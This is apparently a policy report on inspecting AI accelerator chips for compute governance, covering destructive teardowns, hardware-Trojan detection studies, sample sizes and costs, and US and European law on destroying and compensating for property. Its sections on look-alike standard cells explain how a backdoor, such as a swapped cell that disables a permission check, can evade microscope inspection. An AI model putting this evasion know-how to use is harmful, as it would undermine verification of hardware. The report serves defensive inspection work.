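Inspectors can learn what a chip did from power sensors and from re-running training jobs, and they can identify the chip through attestation. Much of this evidence is weaker if somebody has altered the chip. To rule out alterations, inspectors may have to look inside the silicon, and the most thorough ways of doing so destroy the chip.

Inspectors don't need to destroy a chip to count it, locate it or estimate its training compute. Destroying it may be the only way to find out whether it is counterfeit, was altered at the factory, or has had a security feature disabled.

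Inspectors can usually recognise a counterfeit without opening it, because to pass as real, a fake would have to run at the right speed and sign the attestation challenge with a genuine key. They may need to open a chip that is dead or has no attestation.

A factory alteration is much harder to find. The chip is a genuine product with a genuine key, so it passes attestation, and it may do every ordinary calculation correctly. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can make the trigger for a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a circuit) so rare that no realistic test would set it off.

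Security features often depend on fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer breaks to make a setting permanent, such as locking the port that engineers use for debugging. Software can read these settings, but only through the chip that inspectors suspect. If they don't trust the readout, they have to examine the fuses physically.

### Examinations in order of harm

A laboratory should start with the examinations that leave the chip working and stop as soon as it has an answer.

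| Examination | What it can show | The chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the outside | Sanded or reprinted markings, wrong dimensions, signs of resoldering | Unharmed |
| Electrical tests | Speed, memory, power use, attestation, whether the debugging port responds | Unharmed |
| Ordinary X-ray and CT | Number and size of the pieces of silicon, solder joints, added parts | Normally works; removing it from the server is the main risk |
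| High-resolution X-ray | Individual wires | Probably ruined by the preparation |
| Removing the package | Maker's marks on the silicon, burns, signs of repair | Rarely usable again |
| Stripping and photographing each layer | Wiring and the layout of the circuits | Destroyed |

Electrical tests are cheap, and laboratories already have to run some of them on H200-class chips before export to China. An ordinary X-ray gives a flat image of the package, and computed tomography (CT) combines many such images into a three-dimensional one. An inspector could use either to find an extra component under the lid or a package with too few memory chips, but neither shows transistors.

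Inspectors should treat high-resolution X-ray imaging as destructive unless a laboratory has shown, on a chip of the same model, that the chip still works afterwards. In theory, the method could check every chip without harming any. Dorschel and colleagues note that non-destructive methods so far either need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, or can't show enough detail. Even the synchrotron methods can damage the chip, because a laboratory generally needs a thin piece of silicon to make out individual wires. Technicians have to take the chip out of its package and grind it down, or cut a small piece out of it.

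In a full teardown, technicians remove the chip's layers by grinding and chemical etching, and photograph the exposed surfaces with a scanning electron microscope. This requires expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work. The computing is a minor burden by comparison. For the most demanding chip in their study, Dorschel and colleagues needed about a day on a laptop to analyse the finished images, plus two to four hours of manual checking.

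### What a teardown can find

The main public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues. Moos had designed several chips and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their design files. The team used four chips from different manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller circuits.

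The researchers couldn't add a Trojan to a finished chip, so one of them, Moos, changed the design files instead. The others then had to find the differences between files and chips without knowing what to look for or where. They photographed the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a simple logical operation. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip alone combines 4,225 microscope images.

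The team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Its software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, or about one for every 3,000. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a new method. The original method matches pictures of whole cells and, where necessary, compares their patterns of vias (vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots). The new method uses only the positions of each cell's vias and tests whether a different type of cell would fit them better. The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another.

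| Chip generation | Original method: found | Original method: false alarms | New method: found | New method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre images because it misclassified bright specks as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since they fail for different reasons. The test was also small, with six changes per chip. A method that missed a third of all changes would still find all six about 9% of the time.

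### Changes that leave almost no trace

Some changes would be harder to find than those Moos made. A knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that do different things but look alike, so Dorschel and colleagues looked for such cells. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 images into a clean model of its vias. They then scored how well the vias matched in every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, from 0 (none match) to 1 (all match).

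Most pairs were easy to tell apart. Similarity scores averaged between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre chip. But five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip had a perfect score, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. The closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97.

Nearly all the perfect matches are between components with opposite functions. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, while a buffer passes the signal on unchanged. In the 28-nanometre chip, some inverters and buffers have their connections in exactly the same places, so an attacker can replace one with the other without moving any wires, and the altered chip looks the same as the original in the microscope images.

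To show what this could do, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Ibex checks whether a program has permission before letting it use protected memory. They swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre version, and three in a 65-nanometre version, so that the check always passed. Any program could then read secrets such as cryptographic keys. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but they already had images of nearly all the cells it would contain.

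A sharper microscope would not tell these pairs apart, because their patterns are the same. Removing the layers from the front takes more work and would reveal little or nothing more about them. Some microscopy techniques show the chemical treatment of the silicon, which could separate some of the pairs and might also reveal sabotage to the chemistry of the transistors. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting such images at an even quality across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

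Designers can prevent such swaps far more cheaply by avoiding the look-alike cells, so that an attacker who puts one in has to replace something that looks different. Leaving nine types of cell out of the 28-nanometre Ibex design made it 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. It's too late to do this for chips already in data centres, but a government buyer or a treaty could require it for future ones.

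### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

These results probably overstate what a laboratory could find in a current AI chip. Nvidia's H100 is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as circuits shrink, though they base this on one 28-nanometre chip. They still expect their method to work on newer chips as long as the vias remain clear and distinctive.

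The size of the job is a more certain obstacle. Ansari gives the H100's transistor count as 80 billion. If half of them were in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip would have 4 billion cells. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a laboratory would have about 1.3 million false alarms to check, which would take one person 11 working years at one minute each. The laboratory would also have to take around 30 million images if each covered roughly 135 cells, as with the 65-nanometre chip. It would need separate design files for the stacks of memory chips in the package.

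Searching a small part of the chip is much more realistic than searching all of it. Ansari describes a proposed security block that would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the H100's total. A laboratory that knew the block's location could photograph only that area. A teardown is therefore better suited to checking a particular security feature than to showing that a whole chip contains no Trojan.

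Either kind of search needs the design files, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Without them, the laboratory can compare one chip with another, but it will miss any alteration that both have.

Comparing a chip with its design also can't reveal a weakness in the design itself. Inspectors can look for such weaknesses by examining the design in software, without touching any hardware. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI tools to plan and write tests for one part of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. In simulation, that part accepted all 31 requests they sent and passed 30 of them on to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission; the other request went to an unused address. This is not necessarily a vulnerability, because another part of a finished product may do the checking. But a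 chip with this behaviour would match its design, so opening more chips to compare them with it would not reveal the behaviour.

### How many chips to destroy

The number of chips a laboratory has to destroy depends mostly on how the chips were altered. Factories print circuits onto silicon through patterned plates called masks, and use the same set of masks for many chips. If someone changes the design before the factory makes the masks, every chip made with those masks will have the change. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single employee with access to the design files, or an outsider who intercepted the files, could do this.

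In that case, one chip can answer the question for all the others. Destroying three is safer, because dust or careless grinding may spoil part of one chip, and the laboratory can fill the gap with images of another. If the manufacturer revised the masks or used two factories, inspectors need a few chips from each version. More chips than that add little, because a laboratory that can't tell an inverter from a buffer will make the same mistake on every chip. The money is better spent on a different kind of imaging.

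The calculation is very different if someone altered the chips one by one. If 1% of 10,000 chips are altered, inspectors need to sample 294 chips, the same number as in a count, and a teardown destroys all 294.

A Hopper chip costs about $33,000, including its share of the rest of the server. This figure is based on the price of the May 2025 server shipment to Shanghai and assumes eight chips per server. The table uses this price and leaves out the laboratory's fees.

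| Suspected alteration at a site with 10,000 chips | Chips destroyed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| In the shared design | 3 | $99,000 |
| In 5% of chips, one by one | 59 | $1.9 million |
| In 1% of chips, one by one | 294 | $9.7 million |
| In 0.1% of chips, one by one | 2,588 | $85 million |

If newer chips cost $50,000 each, the cost of 294 would rise to $14.7 million. These figures also assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip. If it missed half, the cost would roughly double. Time may be an even tighter limit, since a laboratory that took one week per chip would need more than five and a half years for 294.

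Inspectors should rarely have to open or destroy a chip. To alter only some chips inside the silicon, a factory would normally need a second set of masks, and the altered chips would then come in batches that inspectors can sample separately. Tampering with individual chips is more likely to happen after manufacture, through changes to fuses, firmware, the package or the circuit board. Gentler tests are much more likely to find this kind of tampering.

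A sensible compromise is to run the electrical and X-ray tests on all 294 sampled chips and destroy only those that look unusual. If 1% of the site's chips were altered, the sample would contain about three of them. Destroying those three and three normal ones for comparison would cost about $200,000. This approach would miss any alteration that the electrical and X-ray tests can't detect, so inspectors should be able to explain why they expect those tests to reveal the tampering.

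### Sparing the operator's hardware

Inspectors often don't need a chip that the operator is using, because they can check for a suspected problem in the shared design on any chip made from the same masks. If they suspect tampering at one site, however, they have to choose from the machines in that data hall, because a chip from elsewhere wouldn't reveal it.

**Spares and failed units** are the cheapest chips to open when the question is about the design. A site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year at the failure rate in the earlier example, so inspectors could get three without taking a working chip out of service. The manufacturer may expect failed chips back under warranty and would have to agree to give them up. Failed chips are a poor substitute for a random sample of the site, because the operator could influence which chips count as failed and because collecting 294 would take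 six and a half years.

A laboratory can compare a suspect chip with a **reference chip**, which the manufacturer can supply along with a record of its masks and production batch. A rival state may suspect the manufacturer of choosing a clean one, so it would do better to buy chips anonymously from several dealers and check that they match the manufacturer's. Any difference may be the first useful evidence.

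**Parts designed to be swapped out** make destruction much less disruptive. The optical splitter in a network tap is simple and cheap compared with an AI chip. If technicians can replace it in minutes, inspectors can take one to a laboratory whenever they like. The same could be true of some future security hardware. Ansari describes a proposal for a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. If that processor were on a removable module, inspectors could destroy a few modules without damaging the AI chips.

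Ansari also argues that hardware for governance should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That standard suits destroying occasional chips for inspection, because the operator knows that any part might go to the laboratory, and the laboratory can detect tampering if it leaves a recognisable trace.

**Splitting samples** protects both sides from a careless or dishonest laboratory. The parties can choose six chips together and take three each, or examine different parts of the same chip.

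In *Tessera, Inc. v. UTAC (Taiwan) Corporation* (N.D. Cal. 2015), Tessera sued UTAC for patent infringement and breach of contract. Tessera's expert relied on electron-microscope images of packaged chips, including two that Tessera had bought on the open market and cut open itself. UTAC objected that rough grinding can push soft material out of place, so the images might not show how the packages originally looked.

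Tessera offered to let a laboratory photograph the existing cuts again. The court found that this would not reveal whether the cutting had distorted them. It ordered Tessera to send both packages within three days to a laboratory the parties had chosen, which would make new cuts in undamaged areas. The first laboratory to cut into an AI chip should leave part of the silicon untouched whenever it can, so that someone else can repeat the work.

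### The test US courts use

American courts have long decided whether one side in a lawsuit may destroy an object that the other side also needs. Their rules apply to evidence in civil cases and don't bind a regulator or a treaty body, but they are a good model for deciding whether to open or destroy a chip.

In 1956, a New York court let the owner of a building cut up a safety bolt that had broken under a window washer. In 1977, the Supreme Court of Colorado allowed tests on a tyre that had exploded, after weighing the value of the evidence against the cost of altering the tyre permanently. Magistrate Judge Gesner (2006), in *Mirchandani v. Home Depot, U.S.A., Inc*, drew four questions from the Colorado case:

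1. Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant to proving the case of the side that wants it?
2. Would it make it harder for the other side to present its evidence, or harm that side in another way?
3. Is there a less harmful way to get the same evidence?
4. Are there enough safeguards to limit the harm?

The case concerned a folding ladder that had collapsed under Naresh Mirchandani. The plaintiffs suspected that a locking bolt was too soft and wanted to cut a piece out of it. The defendants suggested photographing the bolt inside its hinge, but a photograph can't show how hard a metal is. They also suggested cutting off only the tip, which might have differed from the rest. Gesner allowed the test, partly because the defendants had already examined the ladder and filmed people climbing it safely.

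A request to destroy a chip is most likely to fail on necessity. Under *Mirchandani*, the side that wants the test doesn't have to prove its theory first, but it can't destroy something just to strengthen a point it can already make. Gesner cites a decision that stopped the US Patent and Trademark Office from destructively testing an applicant's invention, because the office could find out whether it worked without destroying it. An inspector who already has clear evidence that someone disabled a security feature would have a similarly weak case for destroying the chip.

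A court can also approve part of a request. In *Sero v. Tricam Industries, Inc*, another ladder case, in the District of New Jersey, the plaintiffs wanted several tests on the rivets and on a broken side rail. The court allowed most of them. It refused a strength test that would have used up a lot of the rail, because a hardness test needed much less material and might give the same information. The plaintiffs could ask again if the hardness test didn't provide it. The court put the burden of justifying a destructive test on the side requesting it, and required that side to have a hypothesis about what the test could reveal.

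Adapted to AI chips, the procedure could work like this:

1. The inspectors write down the alteration they suspect, what the laboratory would see if they were right, and what they would do differently as a result.
2. They estimate the chance that the laboratory could see it. If the suspected change is a swap between two look-alike cells, an ordinary teardown is pointless.
3. They carry out every gentler test that could answer the question, or explain why it wouldn't.
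4. They look for a substitute chip. If only installed chips will do, they ask for the smallest number that can answer the question.
5. The operator and the manufacturer describe the harm, including lost evidence and exposed secrets, and can propose another method.
6. Someone outside the inspection team approves all of the request, part of it or none of it, and sets the safeguards.

The second step has no direct equivalent in *Mirchandani*, where the court left disagreements about the test's value to the experts. This step matters more for chips, because a clean result may give false confidence if the test couldn't have found the alteration.

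The safeguards can follow the Colorado court's list. The operator should be able to photograph the chip beforehand, know the time, place and exact method, watch the work, run its own tests on part of the sample and see the results. The court also listed the division of costs. An order for an AI chip should add protection for the manufacturer's design files and any keys left in the chip. Constitutional limits on damaging property apply separately.

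### One suspicious server

Suppose a server has eight H200 cards, and seven pass attestation. The eighth signs the inspectors' challenge with a genuine key, but its firmware doesn't match Nvidia's reference values. The mismatch remains after a technician reinstalls the approved firmware and moves the card to another slot. The inspectors suspect someone has disabled the check that keeps the card from loading unapproved firmware, and ask to strip the chip.

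**Need.** They have a specific hypothesis to test. If the check is off, they can't rely on anything the card reports, and they would want to test other cards from the same source. They can't use a reference chip instead, because they suspect something happened to this particular card.

Not enough of the gentler methods have been tried. Nvidia could read the card's fuse settings with its factory equipment while both sides watch. A laboratory could X-ray the card and compare the images with those of two of the seven cards that passed. Taking the whole server out of service for two days would cost about $1,150 in lost computing time, at $3 per chip-hour, compared with $33,000 for a destroyed chip.

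If the chip is destroyed, the operator's financial loss is modest because it can put in a spare card, but the loss of evidence is more serious. If prosecutors later accuse the operator of tampering, its own expert will want to examine that chip, and a spare cannot replace it as evidence. Gesner noted that an earlier court, which had allowed tests on part of a piece of fabric, warned that it might have ruled differently if a test used up the whole item.

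**Safeguards.** Both sides photograph the card, seal it in a numbered bag and send it to a laboratory they choose together. The laboratory keeps the original scans. Nvidia's engineers show the laboratory where the relevant circuits are without handing over the rest of the design.

The reviewer should therefore approve removing the card and the gentler tests, but refuse the teardown for now. If Nvidia's equipment shows that the check is off, the inspectors have their answer and don't need to destroy anything. If the fuses look normal and nobody can explain the mismatch, the inspectors can request the teardown again. The reviewer could then let the laboratory open the chip and photograph only the security circuits, leaving the rest for the operator's expert.

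If the inspectors suspected a backdoor in every H200, this server would be no more useful to them than any other, and they should buy a few cards from dealers instead.

### Destructive tests in AI audits

Private auditors are even further from using these methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and mostly rely on what the company tells them for the rest. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

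One proposal for auditing AI companies places destructive testing of hardware samples at the fourth and highest level of audit, alongside attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams of auditors. An audit at this level is meant to be reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors, and could support an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at the third level would have access to all of a company's models and could examine any of its activities, but could still miss a compromised hardware supply chain.

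In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the fourth level "appears infeasible today". They thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called the date uncertain. Their judgement applies to the fourth level as a whole, which also depends on unfinished tools such as tamper-evident records of everything a company's computers do. Laboratories can already take a chip apart, so occasional teardowns need not wait for those tools.

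Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. That amount could cover a few chips from each design the company uses, but not the $9.7 million needed for 294 chips.

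## Legal limits on damage, and who pays for it

Under American law, a judge who lets a laboratory destroy a chip by stripping it does not also decide who bears the loss. The Fourth Amendment limits how much damage officials may do. If they stay within those limits, the owner is compensated only if some other law requires payment, and often none does.

### How much damage a search may cause

Officials with a warrant have some freedom to damage property. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), FBI agents secretly entered an office to plant a microphone, under a court order that authorised the bugging but didn't mention the entry. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It noted that officers sometimes have to damage property to carry out a warrant, and it let them decide most details of the method, as long as the search was reasonable.

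A warrant to read the serial numbers of chips would probably let technicians open a chassis as a detail of method, even if the judge had not mentioned it. Destroying a chip is harder to defend on that ground, because a teardown serves a different purpose from counting chips and the judge would not have considered it. The legality of regulatory inspections also depends on limits to the inspectors' discretion, so an order should name any destructive test.

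In *United States v. Ramirez* (Rehnquist, 1998), the Supreme Court said that excessive or unnecessary destruction of property during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment, even if the entry was lawful and the evidence remains usable. Police in that case had broken a garage window while looking for an escaped prisoner, and the Court refused to set a higher standard for unannounced entries that destroy property. An inspector who wrecks a server tray to reach a serial number may still be able to use the number, so the operator's practical remedy is compensation.

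Officers don't have to choose the least destructive method. As Clayton (2022) notes in a summary of *Cybernet, LLC v. David*, courts consider how much damage officers did and how it related to what they were looking for. Opening a tray to see the chips inside should be easy to justify. Prising off the cold plates to count GPUs that an inventory command has already listed would be hard to justify, and destroying a chip makes sense only if the evidence is in the silicon.

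The closest Supreme Court case to a destructive laboratory test is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged package and found white powder. A federal agent tested a trace of it for cocaine, which destroyed the trace. The Court held that destroying the trace was a seizure, but a reasonable one, because the amount was tiny and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

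Neither reason applies to a chip. A Hopper chip costs about $33,000, and the images from a teardown show the manufacturer's design as well as any tampering. *Jacobsen* therefore gives inspectors reason to expect a court to treat a teardown as a separate seizure, and little support for doing one without a warrant. The case hardly affects opening a server, which causes no permanent loss if done properly.

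### Dismantling and drilling at the border

Customs officials have more freedom than inspectors inside the country. In *United States v. Flores-Montano*, Rehnquist (2004) held for a unanimous Court that customs officials don't need any suspicion to take apart a car's fuel tank. A mechanic had removed the tank of the driver's car, and an inspector found 37 kilograms of marijuana inside. The procedure took about an hour, and the mechanic could have put the tank back without harming the car. The driver could not name one accident resulting from the many thousands of tanks that officials had taken apart.

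Opening a server at a port is similar, since technicians can close it again and a crated server has no running jobs to interrupt. It would be less similar if customs staff worked without antistatic equipment, because static can damage the components.

Rehnquist's opinion left room for a different rule on destroying a chip. It distinguished dismantling a tank from "potentially destructive drilling" and accepted that some searches might be too destructive to carry out without suspicion. Two appeals courts had already required officials to have reasonable suspicion (specific grounds, but less evidence than probable cause) before drilling into a trailer (*United States v. Rivas*, 1998) and a machine part (*United States v. Robles*, 1995). In a third case, *United States v. Carreon* (1989), inspectors had enough suspicion to justify drilling into a camper. The case for requiring suspicion is at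 least as strong for a chip teardown, because the chip never works afterward, while a drilled machine part may still work.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Cortez-Rocha* (2005) supports the opposite conclusion. Inspectors had cut open a pickup truck's spare tyre and found 42 kilograms of marijuana. The court focused on whether they had seriously damaged the vehicle, and held that they needed no suspicion because the truck could still drive without its spare. It also refused to make inspectors use dogs or scanners first.

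The Ninth Circuit stressed that a spare tyre is not a working part of the vehicle and compared it to a closed suitcase. A customs official might liken one GPU in a rack of 72 to that tyre, but a GPU installed on its board is a working part, and a chip does not conceal goods that inspectors can only reach by cutting it. The comparison is stronger for a boxed spare GPU.

The inspectors in that case had also used gentler methods, though the court didn't require them. A dog had reacted to the truck, and a density meter had given a high reading for the tyre. One judge dissented, fearing that officials could now slash the spare tyre of every vehicle. The majority replied that border staff have more important work to do and that customs records searches and the reasons for them. A regulator that destroys chips should keep the same kind of record and publish the totals.

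### Why the Takings Clause often doesn't pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". The owner doesn't have to show that officials did anything wrong. Lawyers for two owners whose property police had wrecked argued that the clause assumes the government has a good reason for taking property, according to Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026). On that reading, the public should pay the owner when a careful, lawful test destroys a genuine chip.

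Courts have mostly held that damage caused by police is not a taking. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), officers had ruined a Colorado family's house while trying to remove an armed suspect with no connection to the owners. The Tenth Circuit held that this was not a taking because the officers had acted under the state's police power, its general authority to protect the public, rather than eminent domain, its power to acquire property for public use.

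In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected such a broad exemption but still denied the homeowner compensation. Police in Texas had caused about $50,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's home by using explosives and dozens of tear gas grenades against a fugitive inside. The court held that the government does not have to compensate owners for damage that is objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

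The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal, but in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Sotomayor (2024) questioned the result in a statement that Justice Gorsuch joined. Baker would certainly have received compensation if the city had demolished her house to build a park, but she alone paid for a different public benefit. In older cases, the Court denied payment for a building that firefighters destroyed to stop a fire (*Bowditch v. Boston*, 1879) and for oil facilities that the army destroyed before an enemy could capture them (*United States v. Caltex*, 1952). Sotomayor distinguished these cases because the loss of that property was inevitable, whereas the destruction of Baker's home was "necessary, but not inevitable".

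The Sixth Circuit reached the same result as *Baker* for a different reason in *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024). Police had fired about 35 tear gas canisters into a house to arrest the owners' son, a murder suspect. The court relied on an old common-law privilege that lets officers enter and use reasonable force to make a lawful arrest. The court reasoned that because the owners never had a right to keep the officers out, the officers had not taken anything from them.

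The Ninth Circuit also ruled on this dispute, in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett, 2025). A Los Angeles police team had filled Carlos Pena's print shop with tear gas during a 13-hour standoff, and he claimed more than $60,000. The court held that the Takings Clause doesn't apply when officers destroy property "while acting reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety". It cited a 1788 Pennsylvania decision that denied payment for flour the government had seized to keep it from the enemy, and the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who feared that paying for every such loss would exhaust the public finances.

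On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Pena's appeal and two others, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). One came from Amy Hadley. Police had searched her Indiana home for a fugitive who had never been there. The Seventh Circuit had ruled that the Fifth Amendment doesn't require payment for damage from "executing a lawful search warrant", according to Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property* (2026). The other appeal concerned cars that Chicago had seized over parking tickets. In another statement, Sotomayor and Gorsuch urged lower courts to define any police-power exemption "carefully and narrowly" and explain where it comes from, as quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*.

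The refusals leave the appeals courts divided. None of them has decided a case about a destroyed AI chip, so the last column is a prediction for a chip that inspectors pick at random and destroy in a routine test.

| Approach | Appeals courts | Payment for the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage under the police power is never a taking | Seventh; Third and Tenth in unpublished decisions | Probably not |
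| No payment if the damage was necessary for public safety | Fifth, Ninth | Quite likely, since nobody is in immediate danger |
| No payment if officers had a common-law privilege to enter and use force | Sixth | Uncertain, because a routine test is not an arrest |
| The police power gives no automatic exemption, but the damage must be intended or foreseeable | Fourth | Probably |

The Fourth Circuit's test comes from a case in which a county sprayed for mosquitoes and accidentally killed privately owned bees. Inspectors who order a teardown intend to destroy the chip, so a court using that test could not dismiss the loss as an accident.

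A routine teardown also has little in common with these cases. Police respond to an emergency that someone else created, while inspectors choose a chip from a list and could buy another one. The government wants the chip for the information inside it, which is much closer to acquiring property for public use than to fighting a fire. An operator should win this argument in a receptive court, but a company deciding whether to cooperate with an inspection can't rely on getting one.

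### Claims against the federal government

The Federal Circuit is the appeals court that matters most for export officials. A single Hopper chip is worth more than $10,000, and an owner who wants more than that from the federal government for a taking normally has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Appeals from that court go to the Federal Circuit.

Judges disagree about the Federal Circuit's position. Sotomayor grouped it with the Seventh Circuit, while Bennett listed it among the courts that reject a categorical exemption. The court's rulings have favoured the government. In *Acadia Technology v. United States* (2006), customs seized imported computer parts with suspected counterfeit marks and kept them for more than four years, and the importer received no compensation. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held an innocent company's medicines as evidence until they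 expired, and the court again found no taking.

Long detention could be almost as costly for AI chips. If a $33,000 chip lasts four years, it loses about $690 in value each month, and an owner who could have rented it out at $3 an hour loses about $2,200 a month in income. After a detention as long as Acadia's, a chip returned in perfect condition would be worth very little. The government also argued to the Court of Federal Claims, in a 2017 case that Bennett describes, that a valid use of the police power is not a compensable taking.

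### State constitutions

Baker was eventually compensated under the Texas Constitution instead. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of $59,656.59, although everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. The Texas clause covers property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" by the government. In 1980, the Texas Supreme Court had held that the innocent owners of a house were entitled to compensation after police destroyed it to recapture escaped convicts. The court said the government could still defend itself by showing great public necessity, such as war, riot or pestilence, but not mere convenience.

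Georgia's highest court went in a similar direction on 9 September 2026. According to Inverse Condemnation's *SWAT takings*, it held that the state is not automatically immune just because it damaged property while using its police power. Capitol Beat reports that three police helicopters and an aeroplane, looking for illegal drugs, flew so low that they destroyed two rows of a licensed hemp crop. The owner, which had already logged the crop's coordinates as the law required, much as an operator would declare its chips, put the damage at $37,000. According to WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026), Hadley will now pursue her claim in Indiana's courts because that state's constitution has its own compensation clause.

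Bennett notes that in 1995, by contrast, California's Supreme Court rejected a claim much like Pena's. If a state regulator destroyed a company's chips, the company would therefore have a better claim in Texas than in California. But state constitutions don't bind federal officials, so these decisions wouldn't help an owner whose chips BIS ruined in an inspection.

### Access as a condition of a licence

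The government can avoid some claims by making inspections part of a bargain. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that the rule was a taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land. But it exempted some access, including entry that owners have never had a right to refuse, such as a lawful search.

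The Court also said that the government may require access for reasonable health and safety inspections when it grants a permit, licence or registration. The condition must be connected to the reason for requiring the licence and roughly proportionate to the risk. If Congress licensed large AI clusters because of what people could train on them, visits to count chips should meet this test, and a power to open a few trays probably would too.

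A licence that let inspectors destroy chips without payment would be riskier. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop it made them hand over. The Takings Clause protects goods as well as land, and the Court rejected the argument that selling raisins was a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop.

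If a 10,000-chip site had to give up three chips, worth $99,000, the government could argue that the burden was proportionate to the danger. If the site had to give up 294 chips, worth $9.7 million, the condition would look more like the raisin programme. The simplest solution is to write the test and the payment into the licence. The operator would then know the cost in advance, and the government would have less reason to worry about which appeals court hears the case.

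### When inspectors are careless

An inspector who drops a tray may not have violated the Constitution, but would be negligent. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, with several exceptions. One exception bars claims "arising in respect of" the detention of goods by customs or other law enforcement officers.

This exception covers damage to goods during detention, not just the loss of their use. The Supreme Court held this in *Kosak v. United States* (1984), in which customs officials had seized an art collection and the owner complained that some of it came back damaged. In 2008, the Court held that the exception applies to all law enforcement officers, including those with no customs duties. If officials seize a server and ruin it in storage, its owner may have no claim under the Act.

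Congress restored part of this right in 2000. An owner can sue if officials seized the property for civil forfeiture, the owner didn't lose it in the forfeiture, and no court has convicted the owner of a crime that would have justified taking it. This would help a company that got its chips back after a failed forfeiture case, but not one whose chips were taken only for testing or as evidence.

The Act also excludes claims about discretionary policy choices, which might include how many chips to sample, and claims arising in a foreign country, so a Malaysian data centre could not use it if an American officer damaged a rack in Kuala Lumpur. If a laboratory carefully destroys a chip because a judge ordered it to, the Act does not cover the loss, because nobody has been negligent.

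In *Flores-Montano*, Rehnquist mentioned two other statutes under which a motorist might recover for damage, but both offer poor protection for AI hardware. One lets agencies settle certain small negligence claims for up to $1,000. The other lets customs pay up to $50,000 for damage by its officers but excludes commercial property, which includes nearly every AI server.

Suing the inspectors personally is no easier. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officials for violating the Constitution, which is how Pena and Baker started their cases. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow such claims without one.

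### Property rights in Europe

European law gives owners a clearer basis for seeking compensation. Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time". Companies can rely on this protection too. The Charter binds EU institutions, including the AI Office, and national authorities when they apply EU law.

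Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but doesn't mention compensation. However, the European Court of Human Rights requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and it normally considers that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value upsets that balance.

Both texts distinguish between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. Controls don't automatically require compensation, but a control that puts an excessive burden on a single owner can still be unlawful. Opening a server, or switching it off for an hour, would normally count as controlling its use. Holding the server for a year would start to look excessive, especially if the authority could have finished its tests in a week.

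Courts don't always treat the destruction of property as a deprivation, so destroying a chip may not count as one, even though the owner loses it permanently. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the destruction of books that British courts had found obscene. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice allowed authorities to order the destruction of fish from diseased farms without compensation, including fish that showed no symptoms.

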